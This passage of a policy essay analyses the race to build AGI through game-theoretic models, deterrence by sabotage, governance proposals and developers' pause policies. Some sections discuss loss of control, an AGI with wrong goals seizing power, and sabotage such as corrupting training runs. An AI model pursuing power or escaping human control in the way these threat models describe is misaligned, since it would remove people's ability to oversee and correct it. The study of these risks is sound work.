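Actors can change class quickly. For example, the attorney general already had legal power and a legitimate role, and the lawsuit added urgency. Hugging Face had a strong claim but little power over OpenAI, and would have depended on a court, a regulator or public pressure to enforce that claim.

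Mitchell and colleagues' scheme predicts whom managers will notice, not who deserves power. They expect managers to give more priority to stakeholders with more attributes. Criminals holding a stolen model and a company under attack each have two, so counting attributes would give them the same priority.

The classes also leave out benevolence, so anyone who uses them to judge AI developers still needs a separate judgement of their intentions.

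### Why a distrusted leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how an actor's caution can depend on what its rivals think of it and on the size of its lead. Grids, products and types instead treat caution as part of the actor's character.

In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind losing to a rival that builds a working AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers such a loss as bad as a disaster.

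Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety level follows from the choice its rival faces:

1. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then almost *s* − Δ.
3. The follower stays behind as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

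The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

It can't add more precautions, because the follower is keeping its own safety just low enough to win if the leader slows down. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of Δ = 0.1, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
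| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

The size of the lead is the same in every row. The relevant enmity is the follower's towards the leader, so a leader with good intentions will still cut corners if its rival is convinced that those intentions are bad. Convincing the rival otherwise would make the leader's AI safer, even if the leader's values stayed the same.

The model also gives surprising results about information. The risks below come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with enmity set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

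| What each team knows | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners could help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is about 19% if all capabilities are public and 70% if each team knows only its own.

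Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that all teams feel the same enmity, that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that each team chooses its safety level only once. The model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Its public-information case assumes that teams know the lead exactly, but published estimates of the American lead over China range from two months to more than six. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

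### Whether both sides would rather hold back

Teams in that model always want to win and decide only how much safety to give up. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would choose to speed up at all. Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety.

The first country to build AGI receives *F* and the other receives *S*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from 0.5 to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country gains from accelerating alone when

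(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*.

Suppose *F* is 10, *S* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the harm from the danger is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither accelerated. If the harm is 2, they face a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline pace if it expects the other to choose it too.

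A country's view of its rival's character affects *S*, which is what the loser can expect from the winner. If each country trusted the other to share most of the benefits, *S* might be 9 instead of 4. The gain from accelerating would then fall from 1.2 to 0.2, and even a danger that lowers payoffs by 1 would be enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until someone builds AGI. If each country sticks to one strategy and the danger costs 1, both will keep to the baseline pace only if steady development earns enough more per round than being the only country to accelerate. The required difference is about 0.02 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 0.8 when the chance is 80%. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

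In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is always a trust dilemma, the less hopeless kind of game. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing assume, it would also give rivals a reason to attack the project, make any loss of control especially dangerous, and give the few people who commanded it power over their own country. States that understand this should want to race only if they expect their rivals to.

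The paper's example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The text implies that a state racing alone should get 2 and a state holding back alone should get 0. However, the payoff table reverses these two numbers if read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first. Holding back would then be best whatever the other state did, so neither state would need to trust the other.

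With the numbers in the order the text implies, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. In the RAND example with a danger penalty of 2, the threshold is 60%. Both are trust dilemmas, but they require very different amounts of trust. Katzke and Futerman can say that inspections need not be perfect because they think mutual restraint is far better than a race. Someone who sees a smaller difference between the two would need much better inspections.

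They also describe a case in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of extinction. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate the world. If the United States considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it will build. But if it thought domination was half as bad as loss of control, and China was certain to keep control, building and holding back would be equally bad. The decision therefore depends on how the United States expects China to behave after winning.

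### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines uneven power with the possibility that catastrophe is worse than losing. It sorts the resulting situations into four "worlds", named after what the two states do:

- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
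- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Which world results depends partly on *C*, which is how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The table shows the values of *C* that produce each world, calculated from the paper's formulas. The calculation uses the paper's assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and also assumes winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty about who will win. The lead of 0.2 is slightly larger than the 0.15 boost a state gets from racing.

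| World | Equal capabilities | Frontrunner leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A clear lead therefore has mixed effects. It greatly lowers the level of fear needed for both states to pause without relying on trust, because the laggard is less likely to win by racing. But when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard exploits the frontrunner's caution. Between equal states, almost all of that range falls within Trust, where both could pause if each believed the other would.

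Subversion cannot occur in the RAND model, because its two countries are equally capable and either one creates the full danger by accelerating. Once one has accelerated, the other cannot make itself safer by holding back. In the moratorium model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a frontrunner can make the world safer by pausing alone.

The moratorium model represents character by *W*, the difference between winning safely and losing safely. Armstrong and colleagues call the same judgement enmity, and Abraham and colleagues include it in the gap between *F* and *S*. If *W* falls from 1 (winner-takes-all) to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once *C* reaches about 0.8, instead of 1.6.

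Real governments have more options than racing or pausing. They could continue more slowly with more testing, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that this might be rational in some narrow range of conditions. The paper's 15% figure is an assumption that draws on surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes, but those surveys didn't measure how much a government's decision to race would add to the risk.

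### How combining the judgements goes wrong

Exact numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. In the invented example, A looks worse than B if the chance of losing control is above 6.25%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* says that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but uses 15% for its broader category of catastrophe. A reader who used 5% would rank B as more dangerous, while one who used 15% would rank A as more dangerous. Lowering the model's risk of racing from 15% to 5% also raises, from 1.6 to 2.9, the point at which two equal states could sustain a pause.

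Repeating the calculation with every plausible value is a sensible check. If B's chance of misusing victory were 0.5 instead of 0.6, its original product would equal A's, and few people could defend choosing one of those values over the other when judging anyone's character. But A's victory would still be less likely to end badly than B's, so that conclusion deserves more confidence than the ranking by product.

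Cut-offs cause a similar problem in grids. The AI Safety Index gives OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. If an observer called every company above 2.0 cautious, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both qualify. A cut-off of 2.2 would exclude Google DeepMind, and one of 2.3 would exclude OpenAI too. A cut-off near the middle of the wider gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is easier to defend, because a small change in the scores wouldn't move any company across it. The observer should still choose the cut-off before seeing which companies it favours.

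The axes can also influence each other. The three companies that Segal names as the largest sources of AI innovation also have the highest grades in the index, possibly because successful companies can afford more safety researchers and testing. If so, the caution score partly measures wealth, and a developer with less money will look careless even if it does everything it can.

Winning can also change an actor's legitimacy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret American project might defeat a foreign dictatorship and leave a few officials or executives more powerful than Congress and the courts. This could happen even if power did not change their character.

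A product can allow for this only if it uses the chance that the actor would misuse a victory, rather than a score for how it behaves today. That chance may also depend on the kind of victory. Suppose A's 0.5 chance of winning is made up of a 0.4 chance of a narrow win, after which rivals could still resist it, and a 0.1 chance of a decisive one. If A would misuse a narrow win 10% of the time and a decisive win 60% of the time, its product is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, as before. Now suppose its friends help it extend its lead, so that the chance of a narrow win falls to 0.2 and that of a decisive win rises to 0.3. The product doubles to 0.20, although A's character and its overall chance of winning are unchanged.

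## What each category implies for strategy

Crossing power with trust gives four kinds of actor, and writers on AI strategy tend to recommend something different for each.

| Actor | Usual advice | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful and trusted | Support it or join it | It still behaves well after winning |
| Powerful and distrusted | Outpace it, deter it or negotiate with it | Others can stay ahead of it, make credible threats or check what it does |
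| Weak and trusted | Build coalitions, supply inspectors, bargain | It has something the powerful need |
| Weak and distrusted | Deny it dangerous capabilities | Nobody has already published them |

The advice depends on who is judging. Britain might want to join an American AGI project that China would want to deter.

### Powerful and trusted: support it or join it

OpenAI promised in its charter to assist a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival because it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but described a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping the promise would take one of the leader's closest competitors out of the race. The leader could then take more time for safety, though how much more would depend on which competitors remained. If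 OpenAI joined Anthropic, for example, Google DeepMind would still be competing with both.

It is doubtful whether the promise still constrains OpenAI. The company has not publicly said that any rival meets the conditions. When Amodei called on developers to slow down in September 2026, Altman matched Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators, a much smaller step than joining forces.

The main objection to the clause is that OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is aligned, cautious and close enough to AGI. Its investors could lose a great deal if it said yes, so it has a strong motive to find fault with the rival or to predict that AGI is more than two years away. It's fair to say that nobody in 2018 knew enough to write precise conditions, but OpenAI could now name an outside judge and a measurable trigger. Until it does, other developers shouldn't count on its help.

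### Whether a trusted winner would stay trustworthy

An actor that deserves trust now might not deserve it after winning. Optimists answer that past rulers did most of their harm because they needed something from their subjects or feared losing power. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs for income, sometimes hardest when they faced ruin. Famines grew worse when officials told dictators what they wanted to hear. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's labour, would have no rivals to fear and could get honest advice by asking for it. Making everyone rich would cost almost nothing, so even a ruler who cared only slightly about others would probably do it.

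Pessimists think the gap in power causes the harm. Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo caused enormous numbers of deaths, so his character alone can't explain the difference. A ruler who needs nobody's labour also has less reason to keep people content. Such a ruler might prefer an AI that flatters them and gradually lose touch with reality.

The Congo fits both accounts, because Leopold wanted rubber and had unchecked power there. No ruler has ever been both all-powerful and completely secure, so we can't tell from history which factor matters more. Caution still seems right, because nobody could remove a ruler who turned out badly. An optimistic guess is that the chance of a truly horrible outcome is 1–10%, which is a large risk to take with something irreversible.

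Optimists accept the risk mainly because they expect the alternative to be worse. If everyone had an AI that could invent weapons or build better AIs, the most malicious user might decide what happened to everybody else. Neither side thinks it wise to build a superintelligence that obeys a handful of people if humanity can instead wait or build one that follows widely shared values.

### Ways to spread control

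Someone who wants to support a trusted leader can try to limit the leader's power before it wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would regulate the companies and could block an unsafe product, but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Even a rival state could buy a stake, perhaps up to 20%. It would then risk losing profits and votes if it sabotaged the company, and members of its elite might have their own money at risk.

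Poor people would have very little influence in this arrangement, but Bostrom argues that a national project would be even more unequal. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership and about 0.96 for an American government project in which every American had an equal stake and foreigners had none.

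But spreading ownership does not necessarily spread control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and could go to founders and other key parties. If one share in every hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. The Gini figures would then measure how evenly the profits are shared, but not how evenly control of the AGI is shared. Bostrom would ideally distribute the votes widely too.

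If the first AGI project might turn into a world government, Forethought would rather give control of it to governments. It tentatively favours a coalition of democracies, in which the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Larger countries would have more votes, but the agreement would fix each country's share in advance so that none could gain votes after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, so that its members could design a better one with AGI's help. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

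Bostrom objects to American nationalisation because it would exclude everyone outside the United States. Forethought's coalition would include some of those people but still exclude most of them. Forethought argues that this exclusion matters less than avoiding autocracy, since going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting orders of magnitude may be a reasonable way to measure the variety of moral views in government, but it is a poor measure of legitimacy, because people in Nigeria or Indonesia would have no vote, however varied the opinions of Americans and Europeans were.

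Both plans also depend on powerful governments keeping their word. Bostrom would place some data centres abroad, so that other countries could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Forethought expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, probably in a hurry and without foreign partners. If Forethought is right, Bostrom's protections would fail just when investors needed them. His plan is much easier to start, though, because existing companies resemble it, whereas a coalition would have to negotiate a treaty first.

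### Powerful and distrusted: outpace, deter or negotiate

Outpacing a distrusted rival works only if the leader can gain a decisive advantage before the rival steals its models or attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that it could, and they reject proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily spot the project's data centres and that many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would also have no reason to wait while America either gained the power to dominate it or lost control of the AI.

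They argue that the great powers are already in a position they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear weapons make possible. It works like this:

1. A state starts a project that might give it a superintelligence.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival, whether the state keeps control of the AI or loses it.
3. They spy on the project and sabotage it before it succeeds.
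4. States that foresee this don't start such projects, or they accept inspection to show that their projects are harmless.

Rivals would begin with the least violent methods and climb an escalation ladder if those failed.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model's training or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply |
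| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to maintain this balance deliberately. Rivals should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes, and build data centres far from cities. They should also agree not to put data centres deep underground, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

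A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat of sabotage would have to be. Suppose a state gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *L* if rivals wreck it, and *q* is the chance that they do. It will hold back only if

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a state values success at 10 and a wrecked project at -2, its rivals have to be more than 83% likely to wreck the project to deter it. If fear of losing control lowers the value of success to 4, a 67% chance is enough. The threat is therefore least effective against a reckless state, the kind its rivals most need to stop.

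*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage would probably only delay AI, because researchers would keep improving algorithms and chips. As training becomes more efficient or spreads across many sites, a state will eventually not need the huge data centres that its rivals can target. AI might also find and repair a project's security flaws so well that cyberattacks stop working. Rivals would then have only missiles left, and might mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one and strike it.

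The threat also depends on what each side thinks the other believes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and states might take a similar risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then sabotage might be too late.

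Keeping sabotage secret can also undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. But a state that blames bad luck will try again. Sabotage can deter a state only if that state suspects a rival, in which case it may retaliate.

Supporters can reply that an unrestrained race also risks nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* accepts this and does not claim to know which risk is greater. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the time the standoff provides, and the threat of sabotage, to obtain inspections from one another. They do not want the standoff to last for decades either. Deterrence looks more plausible as a way to start negotiations than as a substitute for them.

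The usual objection to negotiating with a distrusted rival is that the rival will cheat. An agreement can address this with verification, which shows whether a state is keeping its promises, and enforcement, which penalizes it for breaking them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets. Both sides would still have to trust the AI inspector. *Against racing to AGI* proposes severe economic sanctions as a starting point for enforcement, but admits that concrete proposals are scarce.

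The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Along with the channel for AI incidents, Washington announced a series of talks in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, but a day later China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

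The next exchange was due by November. On 29 September, four days after Washington's announcement, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The incident channel doesn't limit anyone's training runs. The different names may also reflect different expectations, since talks about AI in general could easily avoid superintelligence.

### Weak and trusted: build coalitions, verify and bargain

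A well-meaning country without frontier AI cannot slow the race by restricting its own AI development. It can still have influence if more powerful actors need something from it. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought notes that countries could threaten to withhold essential components unless the leader shared its model weights. An international project that included the whole chip supply chain wouldn't face that threat, so a leader has reason to offer these countries membership.

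Such middle powers have to act early, because an AGI might help the leader design substitutes for what they supply. They also do better when they act together. The Netherlands restricted sales of chip-making machines to China after pressure from the United States, and a group that included Japan and South Korea would have been harder to pressure.

Under Bostrom's plan, middle powers with money could also gain influence by buying shares through their sovereign wealth funds and voting on which products the company offers. Charities and religious organisations could buy shares and vote on behalf of people too poor to invest. Governments could also bar the company from their markets unless it followed local law. That would give a large market such as the EU considerable influence, but less over a company that could earn almost everything it wanted at home.

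Verification may suit weak and trusted states best, because great powers might accept inspectors from a neutral country more readily than from each other. Sweden set a precedent in nuclear arms control in the 1970s, when it proposed an international group of experts on detecting underground tests with seismometers, years before most countries signed a test ban. Neutral countries could do similar work on monitoring chips and data centres.

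They might also help operate a shared off-switch. Bostrom mentions a technical lock that could disable critical AI hardware when enough parties agree. If the United States, China and three other parties each held a key, and any three keys could trigger the lock, neither the United States nor China could shut down the other's hardware alone or veto a shutdown, which would give the other three key-holders real power.

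A great power could expel the inspectors or remove the lock, and Sweden couldn't make it reverse the decision. Inspectors can still be useful if each great power would hold back once it knew the other was holding back, and expelling them would warn the other power. They can do much less if one side wants to race whatever the other does.

### Weak and distrusted: deny dangerous capabilities

Threats of retaliation may not deter terrorists, so the usual advice is to keep the means of mass harm away from them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with controls on uranium and on the ingredients of chemical weapons. Their plan has three parts:

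- Governments should know where advanced chips are. Exporters would report suspicious orders, chips would confirm their own location, and inspectors would check that owners had really scrapped old ones.
- Developers should protect their model weights from hackers and from employees who might leak them.
- Companies that sell access to a model should check who their customers are and block dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

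The second and third parts don't work for open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can remove the safeguards and use the model without being monitored. Chip controls don't help much either, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders get the same help as attackers. One person's AI might repair a software flaw, or design a cure for a virus that another person's AI created. Supporters also see widely available AI as protection against rule by a few companies or governments.

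This reply is much stronger for software than for biology. A company can fix a flaw and send the patch to millions of computers within days, whereas developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Defenders also have to stop every kind of mass attack, because an attacker needs only one to work. But this is an argument for withholding models with particular dangerous abilities, not for banning all open models. Developers could continue to publish a model's weights unless tests showed that it would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

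Such a limit would work only if nearly every capable developer respected it, including Alibaba and Meta. It might also fail if users later improved a model that had passed the tests. Denial therefore delays rogue actors, which gives time to prepare vaccines and repair infrastructure. Governments would still need to agree on a definition of a rogue actor. Otherwise, a great power could use the label to keep chips from a poor country over a minor dispute.

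### The case against racing at all

The winner's character may hardly matter if the winner can't control its AI. In the invented example of A and B, A's victory was 28 percentage points less likely to end badly than B's, given a 30% chance of losing control. If that chance were 90%, the difference would be only 4 points.

Critics of the plan for a coalition of democracies to lead in AI consider loss of control so likely that they call the contest a suicide race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage, but in this one both sides could lose everything as soon as either builds AGI. The critics would rather have AI tools that people can control, with safety standards like those for aircraft and medicines. The line between permitted tools and prohibited AI would be hard to enforce, because a sufficiently good research tool could help someone build the prohibited kind.

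*Against racing to AGI* makes a more detailed case, and bases it on national self-interest. It lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe:

- An AGI with the wrong goals takes power.
- People misuse an AGI that obeys them.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of disruptions leads to social collapse.
- People gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

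Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first danger. Racing would also make that problem harder to solve. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. Discovering that a model was dangerous would also be less useful if competition prevented its developer from stopping.

The paper summarises its argument in three payoff tables, which can be combined to show what one country receives.

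| What happens | The racers' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting that the lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, if its rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country that couldn't influence its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing.

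The argument needs the further claim that restraint by one country encourages restraint by the other. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back if the country does, and *q* the chance that it holds back if the country races. Restraint is then worth 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when

3*p* > 1 + 2*q*.

If racing would certainly make the rival race too, *p* has to be above 1/3 for restraint to be better. If the rival might hold back anyway (*q* = 0.3), *p* has to be above 0.53. These thresholds are illustrative, because little in the paper depends on its numbers beyond their order. The paper also suggests that extinction might be much worse than defeat. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and restraint would be better even against a rival certain to race.

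*Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that the great powers were not yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. A country that wrongly assumed a race had begun could therefore start one. Private investment has since grown enormously, but a race between companies differs from two governments mobilising to build AGI first.

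### The racers' reply

People who favour racing often agree with their critics about how powerful superintelligence would be. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) finds that the two groups mainly disagree about whether developers will learn to control it in time. Those who expect developers to succeed worry about who will build it first, while those who expect them to fail worry about anyone building it at all. A third group thinks AI will replace much human work without letting anyone dominate the world. If that group is right, neither domination nor extinction is a good reason to race or to stop.

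Racers also argue that safety depends on building more advanced models, because researchers need to study them and may need those models' help to align still better ones. This is a good reason to build capable models but a poor one to build them quickly, because researchers learn more from a model if they have time to examine it before someone builds a much more powerful one.

The racers' most serious argument is that a permanent dictatorship might be nearly as bad as extinction, and more likely. Someone who believes this can want to race despite a substantial risk of losing control. But the risks are very large. Amadori and colleagues record that Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast double-digit risks with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared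 that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton decided that a chance above three in a million would be too high.

Compton was choosing whether to allow a test, whereas the racers think that holding back also carries a terrible risk. They are right to weigh that risk against the risk of racing, but they need evidence that their rival would race anyway and misuse its victory, and that their own side could keep control.

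### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models, but it replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles the formula in which the size of a leader's lead limits how much it can prioritize safety. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful company was close behind, that company might build the dangerous model instead, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. A promise to pause regardless of competitors might therefore make the world less safe.

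The new policy's weakness is that it no longer requires a pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. If every leading company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if all of them thought their models were too dangerous. Anthropic would also judge its own lead, and companies can reasonably disagree about who is ahead.

The policy still allows Anthropic to pause voluntarily, as it did with some of its riskier training in August. But outsiders can no longer rely on Anthropic to stop just because its models are dangerous. To predict whether it will stop, they also have to know how far ahead it thinks it is and how much it distrusts its nearest competitor.

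## How the schemes have been applied to AGI leadership

The best-known classifications of who should lead in AGI come from Americans who trust democracies and distrust China. They disagree about how large a lead democracies need and what democracies should do with it.

### A two-year lead for the free world

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He sorts actors into the United States and its democratic allies, China under the Communist Party, and rogue states such as North Korea, which might steal a model. He argues that the United States and its allies have to reach superintelligence well before the others.

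Aschenbrenner's evidence about power starts with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. The side with that lead might even be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding every enemy submarine.

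He thought China could compete if its government made a serious effort, because it could already make adequate chips, built power stations much faster than America, and could steal American algorithms. His concern about algorithms has held up better than his concern about construction. America's share of new computing capacity has grown since he wrote, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, partly through distillation.

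On benevolence, Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He infers them mainly from how it governs: the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and Xi's indefinite rule. He also cites its threats against Taiwan. He trusts democracies because they let people with different values compete and correct one another's mistakes, not because he thinks their values are better.

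Obedient robot soldiers and police would weaken that defence, because they would free any ruler, elected or not, from the fear of coups. Aschenbrenner recognises the temptation and hopes the American constitutional system would withstand it.

He wants the United States to secure its laboratories against spies, build its data centres at home and work closely with the military. With a lead of about two years, it could spend six months on extra safety work and still finish first. He considers an early treaty unrealistic. The superpowers could reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under that deal, China would accept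 limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

The argument depends most on whether racing produces a lead long enough to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner says that a two-month lead would leave no margin. Published estimates of the lead range from two months to about six and a half months, much closer to his bad case than his good one. The later deal is also doubtful, because China would have to trust a country that no longer needed anything from it, and Aschenbrenner himself expects enormous incentives to strike first before one side pulls away.

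In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (USCC, *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). Hendrycks and colleagues later argued that China would sabotage such a project.

### The entente of democracies

Amodei proposed a coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He called it an "entente", a name that Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also attributes to RAND while arguing that only machines would win the resulting race. The plan has four steps:

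1. Democracies secure the supply chain for powerful AI, expand quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries.
2. They turn their lead in AI into military superiority.
3. They share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that support the coalition.
4. The remaining adversaries find themselves isolated, and eventually prefer the same bargain to competing.

The third step could work well on countries with no prospect of building frontier AI themselves. The fourth is much harder. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the benefits as a sweetener to make autocracies stop competing. But Amodei also wanted democracies to provide information and AI services that autocratic governments couldn't block or monitor. Because the plan is public, the Communist Party can see that it would be accepting medicines and economic growth at the risk of losing power.

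Parent and Rosato's findings about great powers suggest that China is more likely to keep building its own AI. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Xi is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in everything from chips to models.

The proposal uses regime type as evidence of benevolence but sets no test for membership. If membership were limited to liberal democracies as V-Dem defines them, the coalition would have to exclude its intended leader, the United States, which V-Dem has reclassified as an electoral democracy.

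### Amodei's order of possible abusers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei considers who might use AI to seize power or make it permanent. He worries about four tools: autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. He ranks the actors that concern him "in order of severity". They have the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression.

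| Place | Actor | Why he worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese Communist Party | It is second in AI, likeliest to overtake America, autocratic, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around its safeguards | Laws and norms protect citizens, though they are eroding in some democracies |
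| 3 | Non-democratic states with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and run frontier AI on them | They can't develop frontier models |
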